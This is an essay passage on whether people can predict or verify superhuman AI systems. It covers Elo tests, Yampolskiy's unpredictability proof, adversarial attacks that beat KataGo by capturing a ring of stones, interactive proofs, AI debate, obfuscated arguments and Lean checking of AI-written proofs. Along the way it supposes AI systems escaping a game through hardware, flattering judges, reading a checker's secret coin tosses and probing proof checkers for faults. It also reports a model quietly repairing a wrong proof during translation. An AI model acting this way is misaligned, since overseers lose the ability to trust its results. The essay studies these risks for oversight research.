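Chess ratings turn a belief about who will win into a number that results can refute. In the formula developed by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player whose opponent has a rating *d* points higher can expect to score, on average,

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

points per game, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. If the gap is 800 points, 10^(800/400) is 100, so *E* is 1/101. The weaker player should score about 1 point in 100 games.

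Suppose a company claims that its new engine is at least 800 rating points stronger than the world champion, while a sceptic thinks the gap is 400. If the sceptic is right, the champion should score about 9 points in 100 games. They agree in advance that a score of 5 or more will refute the company's claim. Assuming no games are drawn, the champion has about a 0.3% chance of scoring that many if the gap is 800 and about a 95% chance if it is 400. The test doesn't require anyone to judge the engine's moves, and the engine could win despite evaluating some positions wrongly.

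A match against the champion is less useful for measuring larger gaps. If the gap were 800 points, the champion would have about a 37% chance of scoring nothing in 100 games. If it were 1,200, the chance would be about 90%. A score of zero would barely favour the larger gap, so the company would learn more by testing its engine against another engine. The formula also assumes that a single number describes each player's strength, whoever the opponent is. This assumption can fail badly, as it has for some Go programs.

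### Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can predict precisely and consistently what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
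4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The step from 2 to 3 is plausible if being smart means making good decisions and the person has no help. A doctor who could always predict which treatment a system would recommend could make the same recommendations, and would treat patients just as well. But someone who owns a copy of Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, can predict its moves by running the copy under the same conditions. This doesn't make them as good at chess as Stockfish, unless we count the copy as part of the person. The proof therefore has to exclude machine aid, as Vinge's Principle does.

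The proof also leaves open how many decisions a person can't predict and which ones, since it shows only that they can't predict *every* decision. A child who knows tic-tac-toe can predict that a superintelligence playing to win will complete a row of three. If developers built a system that always stopped when someone pressed a button, people could predict its most important decision even if they could predict nothing else it did.

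Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict outcomes and do better than chance on actions. He still concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from the proof, because safety may depend on something that all the possible actions have in common. For example, if a program blocks illegal moves, people know that Stockfish's next move will be legal even though they can't predict which move it will be. The proof doesn't show whether developers could restrict a far more capable system in this way, which remains an open question.

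### Strategies that people would not recognise

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* for us if we cannot think of all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* treats superior intelligence as the classic reason, but not the only one. A less capable program may also surprise people if it searches among strategies that they find hard to explore, so a surprising action does not prove superior ability.

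An agent that plays tic-tac-toe is containable, since anyone who knows the basic strategies can force a draw. According to Arbital, this holds only if the agent has no options outside the game. An agent that could turn its circuits into a radio might get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The same worry applies to the program that passes on only legal chess moves, because it is part of a computer that can affect other things.

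An agent is strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that we don't, and its strategies depend on them in such a way that we couldn't recognise in advance that they would succeed. The definition page on LessWrong gives the example of asking someone from the 10th century how people in the 20th might cool their houses. This person could suggest diverting a stream through the living room. But even with an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they wouldn't expect it to cool anything until they learned how pressure affects temperature and how electricity drives a compressor. An agent can't be strongly uncontainable in every domain, since it has no such strategies in a formal game of tic-tac-toe.

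Strong uncontainability only concerns what we can recognise in advance, so it doesn't rule out an outcome test. If someone installed a working air conditioner in a 10th-century house, the residents could test the prediction "This house will be cooler than the neighbours' by evening" by feeling the air, without learning any physics.

People who test only a predicted result would learn only about the result they had thought to measure. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930, and later in air conditioners. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. By then, people had been able to check that their food was cold for more than forty years, but no such check would have revealed the damage.

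### Without a known goal

To predict that a system will succeed and then test the prediction, people need to know its goal, agree on how to score the result, and observe enough trials. A chess match usually meets all three conditions.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest on the risks of AI, argue that people may never be able to predict whether a highly intelligent system will be safe. They consider the reply that knowing the system's goal is enough, just as we can expect AlphaGo, a Go program, to get closer to winning even if we don't know its next move. They think this reply begs the question on each of three views of what it means for a system to have a *utility function*, a ranking of outcomes from most to least preferred.

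On one view, a utility function just summarises behaviour, so that "rabbits desire carrots" means that rabbits tend to eat carrots. People would then have to know what a system does before they could know its goal. On a second view, the system learns its utility function in training. A robot that reliably finds the red square in a maze may have learned to solve mazes or to like red floors, and the difference may show only when it gets hold of red paint. On a third view, engineers build the utility function into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing such a function would solve the problem, but they consider it a fantasy for the kinds of systems likely to become generally intelligent.

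Their objection to the first view is too strong. If a system has pursued the same result in 10,000 varied cases, that is evidence about the next case, even if "goal" is only a summary of those cases. Arbital likewise suggests inferring a goal from the results that an agent's actions keep producing. But this evidence is weaker when the situation is unlike the earlier ones, and calling the pattern a goal doesn't strengthen the evidence. This difficulty doesn't arise in chess, because programmers write the rules for winning into the engine and every new game resembles earlier games.

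Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give a more general argument:

- P1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
- P2. If a procedure existed that could predict with certainty whether a sufficiently intelligent system would act safely, the system could use it to predict the result of its own deliberation.
- C. No such procedure can exist.

They defend P2 by arguing that the procedure would have to be simpler than the system, so the system could run it. P1 rests mainly on intuition. People do seem to have to weigh the reasons before they know exactly what they will decide. But somebody choosing a restaurant can be certain that they won't have dinner on the Moon. A safety test needs this coarser kind of prediction, about whether the result will fall within an acceptable set. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that we can rule out far fewer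 options for a very powerful system, which would limit how much the restaurant example shows.

They concede that the argument doesn't apply to predictions that are merely probable, since people often know with high confidence what they will decide. Such predictions are enough for the chess match. They doubt that these would be enough for AI safety, because nobody can reliably calculate the margin of error. They also cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as that system. That may be a reason to doubt that people could control a system smarter than themselves, but a spectator who bets on Stockfish only predicts its result, and doesn't need a model of how it searches.

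### Without an agreed score or repeated trials

Even when people know a system's goal, they may disagree about whether the system has achieved it. Suppose a hospital's AI system aims to improve patients' health. In a large trial, its patients live eight months longer on average than the doctors' patients, but are in more pain. One doctor may count this as a success and another as a failure, and more trials of the same kind would not settle their disagreement. They could make the prediction testable by agreeing beforehand to count only survival, but it would then be a prediction about survival rather than health.

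A small number of trials causes a different problem. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest Go program. KataGo was limited to 20 seconds per move, and Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had thought even one win would be a success for Shin, and some analysts had suggested he might need six stones.

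Shin lost the first game. His estimated chance of winning had briefly exceeded 99% before he made a critical mistake in a corner, according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

The experts had forecast results, and the outcome counted against their forecast, but it came from only three games. If Shin had a 20% chance in each game, he would win at least two of the three about 10% of the time. If he had an even chance, he would do so 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio of about 5 favours an even chance, but it would not convince anyone who had good reason to believe the 20% figure. Shin said he couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones.

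Some predictions cannot be tested repeatedly. The forecast that superintelligence will kill everyone is an extreme case, which is partly why people dispute whether it is falsifiable.

### Endpoints and paths outside chess

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that endpoints are easier to predict than paths. Their example is a chess match against Stockfish 17, whose moves we can't predict but which we know will win. They claim the same is true of AIs that steer the real world. The smarter these AIs are, the harder it is to predict their actions, but the easier it is to predict that they will reach whatever destination they are steering toward.

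An endpoint is easier to predict than the steps leading to it when something corrects for disturbances along the way, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Stockfish does this in chess by searching for another way to win, whatever its opponent plays. Without such correction, the endpoint can be harder to predict. The weather in a month is harder to forecast than the weather in an hour, and where a pinball ends up is harder to predict than its first bounce.

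The system also has to be much better at steering than whatever opposes it. Stockfish's strength is little help in predicting who will win when it plays an equally strong engine. Luck matters too, since an excellent poker player can easily lose a single hand. An AI system that acts in the world may face governments, companies and other AI systems, and its success may depend on events it can't foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a superintelligence would handle all of these as easily as Stockfish beats us. The comparison would hold if they were right, but chess can't show that they are.

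A bigger difference is that we know Stockfish's goal, so we can predict who wins if we expect Stockfish to achieve it. If a superintelligence has the alien preferences that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, we can't predict anything specific about the future from the claim that it will get whatever it wants, unless some outcome follows from almost every possible goal.

They think almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to use resources that humans need to survive. Others have made similar predictions without knowing the exact goal. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought one could predict that a superintelligence would start colonising space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. Nielsen's proposal doesn't depend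 on the system's goals, but Bostrom's forecast does, because a system whose only goal was to stay on Earth and solve equations might not colonise space. The argument that everyone will die depends on how common such exceptions are, and chess provides no evidence about that.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Most of the games that established KataGo's strength were against opponents trying to play good Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's neural network to anticipate its replies.

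Their first program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, choosing its moves without looking ahead. The program got KataGo to pass too early, while the program was still ahead under the scoring rules used to train KataGo. Many human players would have considered KataGo to be winning. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the program lost all of its next 1,000 games.

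They then trained another program against this protected version. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The new program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before it loses the ring. Looking ahead helps KataGo, but not enough:

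| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games won by the attacking program | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it examines 4,096 positions. Examining 10 million would take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

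The attacking program is a poor Go player. It loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, yet it scores 97.3% against KataGo. Elo's formula would convert that score into a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, but no single set of ratings can fit all three players' results. Access to a stronger player's likely moves also need not make a player equally good. The program could have copied the moves that KataGo's network suggested, but it learned to exploit them instead.

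One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the games and repeated the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. This refuted the claim that KataGo would beat any human in an even game. Spectators didn't need to understand KataGo's moves to see who had won.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. This stopped the original program, but after more training a new version of it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after the developers had extended it, along with two others. In one of these, KataGo went through nine rounds in which an attacker looked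 for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They trained fresh attackers against each defence:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
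| Extra training positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker with the 65% win rate won only 27% of its games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. Another attacker won 81% of its games against the version that had gone through nine rounds, but only 4% when that version examined 4,096 positions instead of 512. All but the first attacker in the table used some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues note that humans can easily defend against every variant.

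These attacks also show when it is a mistake to defer to a stronger player. KataGo is wrong to leave its ring undefended, and an amateur who thinks the ring is in danger is right. The amateur might still assume, as with Deep Blue, that they have missed something, because in ordinary games that would usually be true.

The narrower claim, that KataGo beats humans who play ordinary Go against it on even terms, still held. Before his match, Shin said it was currently impossible to win such a game against AI. Tseng and colleagues tested versions of KataGo only up to May 2024, so their results don't show whether the program Shin played two years later would still have lost its ring of stones.

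## Checking answers one could not have found

An amateur who thinks KataGo's ring of stones is in danger can prove it by capturing the ring. Other kinds of answer can be checked with a *certificate*, which is extra information that lets a weaker party verify an answer it could not have found. A certificate lets people judge some behaviour that would otherwise be far beyond their ability to evaluate.

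### Factors and the class NP

Someone looking for the two primes that multiply to 8,051 by trying primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83. But anyone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The search is easy too for someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7).

Nobody knows a good enough shortcut for factoring large numbers. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. A person could check their answer by hand in a few days by multiplying two 125-digit numbers, which takes 15,625 single-digit multiplications and many additions.

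Computer scientists use the class NP to describe questions of this kind. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check quickly. More exactly, a set *L* of inputs for which the answer is yes is in NP if there are a checking program *V* and a polynomial *p* such that

$$x\in L \iff V(x,w)\text{ accepts for some } w \text{ of length at most } p(|x|)$$

Here *w* is the certificate and |*x*| is the length of the input. *V* must also finish within a polynomial number of steps, such as |*x*|³. If the answer is no, *V* rejects every certificate, so the checker does not have to trust whoever supplied the certificate.

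Even if a problem is in NP, a "no" answer is not guaranteed to have a short certificate. For example, someone can show that three colours are enough to keep neighbouring countries on a map different by colouring the map. When three colours are not enough, nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove it for every such map.

Most computer scientists believe that finding answers to NP questions is harder than checking them, but nobody has proved it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow the search must be for one such problem, in October 2026. Even if the disproof is correct, finding answers could still be much harder than checking them.

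### Testing a prover with secret coin tosses

When no short certificate is available, a checker may still be able to test a claim by asking questions. A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of labelled dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one can produce the other, and that relabelling is a certificate that they are isomorphic. Showing that two graphs are *not* isomorphic is harder, because graphs with 20 dots have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible relabellings, and every one has to fail.

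In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a test for this. A prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic, and a checker who cannot tell proceeds as follows:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The checker shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The checker compares this answer with the coin toss, and rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

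If the claim is true, the shuffled graph is isomorphic to only one of the two originals, so a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the checker shuffled. For example, if A is a ring of six dots and B is two separate triangles, the ring stays in one piece no matter how the checker shuffles the labels, so the prover can tell it from B.

If the claim is false, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from A or B, so the prover can only guess and passes each round with probability 1/2. The chance of passing 20 rounds is 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million. Someone who cannot taste a difference between two wines could use the same method to test a friend who says he can.

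The checker gets strong evidence that the graphs differ but may have no idea how. This evidence depends on the coin tosses staying secret, because an AI system that could read the checker's computer would pass every round whether or not the graphs differed.

### Why IP equals PSPACE

Random questions also let people check calculations that are far too long to repeat. Suppose *g* is a polynomial in 100 variables, with degree at most 3 in each. A prover claims to know the sum of *g* over all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1.

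The checker asks the prover for the sum with the first variable left open. This gives a polynomial *s*(*X*), and *s*(0) + *s*(1) should equal the claimed total. The checker then sets the first variable to a random number *r* and asks the prover to justify the value *s*(*r*) in the same way, with the second variable left open. They repeat this for each remaining variable. After 100 rounds every variable has been set to a number, and the checker only has to calculate *g* once.

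If the claimed total is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points. If the checker picks *r* at random from a million numbers, the false polynomial will almost certainly have the wrong value at *r*, and the prover must then defend another false claim. Over 100 rounds, the prover's chance of getting the false total accepted is at most 300 in a million.

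Carsten Lund and three colleagues introduced this method around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. IP contains the questions for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a quick checker of the right answer but has almost no chance of convincing it of a wrong one.

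The theorem means that a checker who questions a prover with the answer can quickly verify anything a computer could work out with reasonable memory and unlimited time. One example is whether White can force a win within *n*² moves on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard. The theorem doesn't contradict the time limits on bounded evaluators, because those limits apply to evaluators working alone. But it doesn't supply the prover, who might need longer than the age of the universe to work out the answers.

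### Debate before a human judge

People cannot turn most of the questions they ask AI systems into polynomials. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method that needs only ordinary language. Two AI systems, both trained to win the debate, answer a question and take turns making short statements. The system wins if a human judge decides that it gave the most true and useful information.

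In one example, a person asks where to go on holiday, and one system recommends Alaska while the other recommends Bali. The system arguing for Alaska points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Its opponent replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person might not have thought of the passport, but can judge each of these remarks.

"AI safety via debate" makes a theoretical claim about a judge modelled as a program that must finish in polynomial time. This judge can settle questions in NP when one system supplies evidence unopposed, and every question in PSPACE when two systems debate perfectly.

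Chess shows why a second system helps. Suppose two systems give different answers about whether White can force checkmate within 100 turns, counting both players' moves. The system that answered yes plays White and the other plays Black. With 30 choices at each turn, there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ possible games, but the judge only has to see how one of them ends. If White can force checkmate, a perfect player will do it whatever Black tries, so the judge reaches the right verdict without knowing why any of the moves were good.

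Human judges are less reliable than this imaginary program, and a debater might win by flattering them. Irving and colleagues based their hopes on a conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which researchers have since tested with human and AI judges. Another problem is that the theorem assumes perfect debaters, who would always know where an opponent's argument goes wrong.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

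Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020) how, when debaters are imperfect, a dishonest one can give a long argument containing a mistake that neither can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to point to a false step.

Suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. He divides the possible factors into a million ranges and asserts separately that each one contains no factor. His opponent knows that he is wrong, because a computer can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But she doesn't know which range contains a factor, and the judge has time to follow up only one assertion. If just one of the assertions is false, she has a one in a million chance of choosing it.

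In this case, she could show the judge the quick test instead. Her position is harder if she has no separate proof. A judge who accepts every argument that nobody has refuted will believe the dishonest debater. Rejecting every long argument would avoid this, but the judge would then also reject true conclusions that need a long argument.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability and doesn't have to identify a false one. If the prover objects that an estimate is too high or too low, the debate moves to smaller claims until it reaches one that a human can judge.

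In the factoring example, the estimator could give each of the million assertions a probability of 99.9999%. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it cannot expect to gain by objecting to any particular estimate. But the number is prime only if all the assertions are true, and their estimated chances of being false, one in a million each, add up to 100%. The estimates therefore give the judge no reason to accept the conclusion.

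Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, under assumptions including that people judge the smallest claims correctly and that true claims have *stable* arguments, meaning that small errors in the estimates would not change the conclusion. A correct proof with a million indispensable steps could fail the stability condition, because slight doubts about each step would add up to doubt about the whole proof. This kind of debate is probably better suited to conclusions with several separate lines of support. Nobody knows how many of the questions people want answered have stable arguments.

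### What has become of OpenAI's proofs

Mathematicians can check a long proof in which every step is necessary by writing it in Lean, the formal language that Math Inc. used for the primitive-set proof. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A mathematician can still leave a gap by writing "sorry" or assume something by adding an axiom, but Lean can list both, so readers don't have to search for them.

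AI companies have relied heavily on this kind of checking in 2026. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 1 August, in which every result came with a formal proof. OpenAI took responsibility for the results' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

OpenAI's next big release was much less uniform. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many had Lean proofs, but a company representative said it had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

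A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says that OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

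The number of problems a model attempts matters a lot if nobody has checked its proofs. Suppose a model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes convincing but wrong proofs for another 100. A quarter of its apparent successes are then false, and mathematicians have to find out which. Lean would reject all 100 wrong proofs, and the other 300 would be valid however many attempts had failed.

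OpenAI's most famous claim so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof that it can, along with a Lean version. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found the proof in about 88 hours and that writing and checking the Lean version took another 17.

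The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each for solutions to this problem and six others. The institute said three days later that the problem had "apparently been settled", but that it would not hurry its review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also believed the proof was technically correct.

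### Two versions that do not match

OpenAI described the Lean code as a formalisation of its paper, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two do not match. In one place, OpenAI's paper claims that four extra derivatives of a function are enough to control another function, but the Lean version uses five and therefore proves a weaker result. In another, the two versions prove different bounds by different arguments.

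Bastounis and colleagues use a much simpler example to show how such a mismatch can arise. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the original proof was wrong.

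Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times. The mismatch between the paper and the code mainly affects mathematicians who want to use the paper's intermediate results, because the Lean check doesn't establish whether those are correct. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in the general case, harder than any computational problem, though people can still compare a particular paper with its code.

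### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

A stronger case is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns a function ζ whose zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their expected spacing. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second for 16 hours a day would take almost ten months.

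The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis. The communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland separately confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

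None of this would help if the statement in Mathlib were not the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, it reads:

$$\text{If } \zeta(s)=0,\ s\neq 1 \text{ and } s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

Re(*s*) is the real part of the complex number *s*. Textbooks don't usually mention the condition *s* ≠ 1, because ζ has no value there. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ one at 1 by convention, and the condition keeps this value from affecting the hypothesis. Such conventions can mislead people. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, so a carelessly written theorem may be true in Lean even though the statement its author intended is false.

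Mathlib's statement is unlikely to contain a mistake that Claude's proof exploited. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have fitted it to Claude's argument. They also formalised a known theorem about primes in the same project, and serious errors in the underlying definitions would probably have prevented this. People therefore had to judge a few lines and the definitions behind them, and could leave the 17 million lines to the checkers.

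A committee of five physicists did a similar job for another of OpenAI's claims, that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound. The theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee checked whether the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They were satisfied, although they wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI had chosen the committee, and the written proof was still unpublished. But the committee has released the Lean version, so other people can check it.

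### Whether the result matters

Even a correct theorem may not answer the question people cared about. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official wording allows this, but the proof left open whether a fluid could reach infinite speed on its own. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed in November that it can. According to Hindustan Times, they did not release a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so nobody outside the team could fully verify the result.

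Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, partly because they can use the ideas elsewhere. Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans" and that humans can't learn much from it as it stands. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge wrote that his summary of Claude's part of the Riemann proof "might make zero sense".

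The Clay Institute awards its prize only for published proofs that mathematicians generally accept. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president said it had drawn up these rules "in a pre-AI era", and it had not yet decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

### Tasks without certificates

Most work outside mathematics has no certificate, because nobody can specify a check that every wrong answer would fail. Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment for ageing and supplies a thousand pages of valid deductions about its effects. Lean can check that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the treatment could still harm patients if a premise about the human body is false. People have to find out whether the premises are true by studying patients or running experiments.

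In other tasks, people don't agree on what the system should prove. A government that asks for the best housing policy would first have to decide how to weigh lower rents against more green space. Omissions cause trouble too, because every sentence in a summary of medical research can be accurate even if the summary leaves out the one trial in which patients died.

People can sometimes get a certificate for part of a task. A programmer might ask for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer also has to require that the returned list contain the original items, and perhaps that the program not send them to anyone else. For a large program, nobody may be able to think of every requirement that is needed.

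### Who checks the checkers?

Anyone who relies on a certificate also has to trust whatever checks it. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that we can trust a formal proof only as much as the program that verified it. That program needs verifying too, as does whatever verifies it, and so on forever. He concludes that people can keep raising the probability that a proof is correct but can never be certain of it. He adds that the chain of verifiers typically ends with a human, whose inner workings nobody can verify.

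This rules out complete certainty, even about 83 × 97 = 8,051, but it doesn't show that formal proofs are less reliable than other proofs. Yampolskiy himself cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and most of those went through human reviewers.

The remaining doubt depends on whether the checkers' errors are independent. If each of three checkers has a 1% chance of accepting a particular false proof, the chance that all three accept it is one in a million if their errors are independent, but still 1% if they all contain the same mistake. Different people wrote the checkers for the Riemann proof, in different programming languages, which makes a shared mistake less likely.

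According to the joint statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), two of those checkers have also been formally proved to reject every false proof, assuming set theory is sound. This doesn't end the regress, because something had to check that proof too, and one has to trust set theory. But a contradiction in set theory would threaten much more than the Riemann hypothesis.

Faults in a checker are more dangerous when an AI system is searching for something the checker will accept. A model that makes thousands of attempts may trigger a fault that no human author would have. To guard against code that might interfere with the checking, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof checkers on an exported copy that contained no executable code.

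The regress is more troubling when the checker is a large AI system. An expert can read all of a small proof checker, but nobody can tell from a trillion parameters whether a model will judge well. A language model trained on much the same data as the model it checks may also accept the mistakes it was meant to catch.

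## Testing when the right answer is unknown

Even without a certificate, people can sometimes show that an answer is wrong when they don't know the right one. Software testers have long had to do this. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program *non-testable* if nobody can determine its correct output, or if doing so would take too much work. Many useful programs are non-testable, because people often write a program to find an answer they don't have, such as how air will flow over a new wing.

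Weyuker noted that testers can still reject some outputs. If a program values a large bank at $300, an accountant knows there is a mistake without knowing what the bank is worth. Testers can also have someone else write a second program for the same task and compare the outputs. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree, since programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

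*Metamorphic testing*, which T. Y. Chen and two colleagues introduced in 1998, needs only one program. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 37.2 degrees but knows that it equals the sine of 142.8 degrees, so a program that gives different values for the two has a fault. In 2014, Vu Le and two colleagues used this idea to test compilers, which translate code into instructions for a machine. They deleted parts of programs that never ran on a given input, which should not have changed the result for that input, and found 147 confirmed bugs in two widely used compilers.

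### Chess positions that must have the same value

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply the same idea to AI systems that may be better than any human judge. Their rules have the form

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\implies Q(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

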